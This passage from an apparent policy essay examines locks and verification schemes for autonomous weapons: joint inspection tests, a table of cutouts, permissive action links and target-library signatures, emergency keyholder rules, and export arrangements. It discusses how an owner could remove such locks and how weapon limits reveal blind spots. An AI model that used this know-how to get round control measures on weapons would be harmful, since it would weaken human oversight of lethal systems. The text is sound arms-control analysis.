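Joint testing would narrow the gap. Inspectors could drive their own vehicles and fly their own aircraft past one turret with its ammunition removed, and record what it tried to engage. One thorough test could then cover every turret with the same hash, sensors and settings, which is probably the best use of a hash. These tests would need the owner's cooperation, unlike the missile tests that radars watched under the ABM Treaty, and they would cover only the objects that the inspectors thought to bring.

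### What is already in use

| Lock or proof | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cutouts that stop a gun firing at its own ship | In service for decades |
| Permissive action links | In service on American nuclear weapons |
| Firing controls without software | Designed for a US Navy helicopter gun |
| Secure start-up | Routine in commercial devices, with little public detail about weapons |
| Target library that needs several independent signatures | On paper |
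| Separate gate limiting the class of target | On paper, though some guns have limits on direction and speed |
| Models that resist retraining | Laboratory tests, with poor results |
| Attestation of target libraries to foreign inspectors | On paper |
| Sealed engagement logs for a treaty body | On paper since 2013 |

Armed forces have adopted the locks that protect them from their own weapons. Firing cutouts stop a ship's guns from hitting the ship itself, and permissive action links stop thieves, allies and disobedient officers from using nuclear weapons. The locks that have been proposed but not adopted would mainly protect other people, and they would restrict the government that paid for the weapon.

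### Secrecy, emergencies and the owner's key

Governments object that inspections would expose military secrets. In the Geneva talks, Turkey has already ruled out sharing source code or training data. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, replies that nobody needs to read the software. The state would keep its own records and release them only in an orderly inquiry, or perhaps for a small quota of random checks. Cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs strengthen this reply.

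They don't fully answer the objection, however, because some of the secrets lie in the weapon's behaviour. An enemy who learned that a gun could never fire at anything slower than 40 m/s would build a drone that flew at 35. Joint tests would reveal such blind spots to every inspector present. A state could more safely reveal a limit that attackers cannot exploit, such as a turret's inability to fire at people on the ground, provided other weapons guard the turret against infantry.

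Emergencies are a more serious problem. An enemy can change its drones within weeks, and the Pentagon's directive requires that technicians be able to reprogram AI weapons rapidly. If every change needed three signatures, the delay could get people killed. One solution is to let two of the three keyholders approve an emergency library for 30 days, after which the gun would return to the previous library unless all three agreed to keep the change. The US Navy removed its anti-satellite modification in 2008 partly because the modified ships could do nothing else, and an expiry date would create similar pressure to reconsider. But in a war that lasts for years, the keyholders might renew the emergency library every month without much thought.

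The hardest objection is that the owner controls the lock. Casper and colleagues point out that anyone who holds an AI model can trivially disable safeguards outside it, and an army holds the whole weapon. Even nuclear locks have depended on their owner's cooperation. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear safety, said that until 1977 the US Air Force kept the code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros because it worried that the real codes might not be available in a crisis. The Air Force replied that it had never used such a code to enable a missile, but that doesn't rule out that it had set the code to zeros.

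Permissive action links worked better when one government held the codes and another had the weapons. They let the United States station bombs with its allies without giving those allies the power to use them. When the Soviet Union broke up, the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal was in Ukraine, but Russia controlled the codes. Exported sentry guns and counter-drone turrets could work the same way. The maker could sell them with a target library that only its own government could widen, so a customer who wanted to add people as targets would have to ask that government. Some buyers would refuse because of the kind of fear Pakistan reportedly had, that American nuclear locks might contain a hidden switch.

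The idea is much less realistic between rivals. Aarne and Petrie suggest that their hardware could one day verify that military systems are configured only for defence, but they call this one of the most speculative ideas in their report. They leave open how to stop a country from replacing the controlling chip with an unrestricted one when war begins. They also do not know how foreign inspectors could check that the chip was properly installed without learning too much about the rest of the weapon.

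A lock that its owner can remove may still be useful if removing it takes time and leaves evidence. If the only barrier is a password, one officer can remove it in a minute. But an army that has to open 2,000 turrets to add lorries to their targets needs parts, technicians and written orders, and an official could object to any of these or a foreign intelligence service could notice them.
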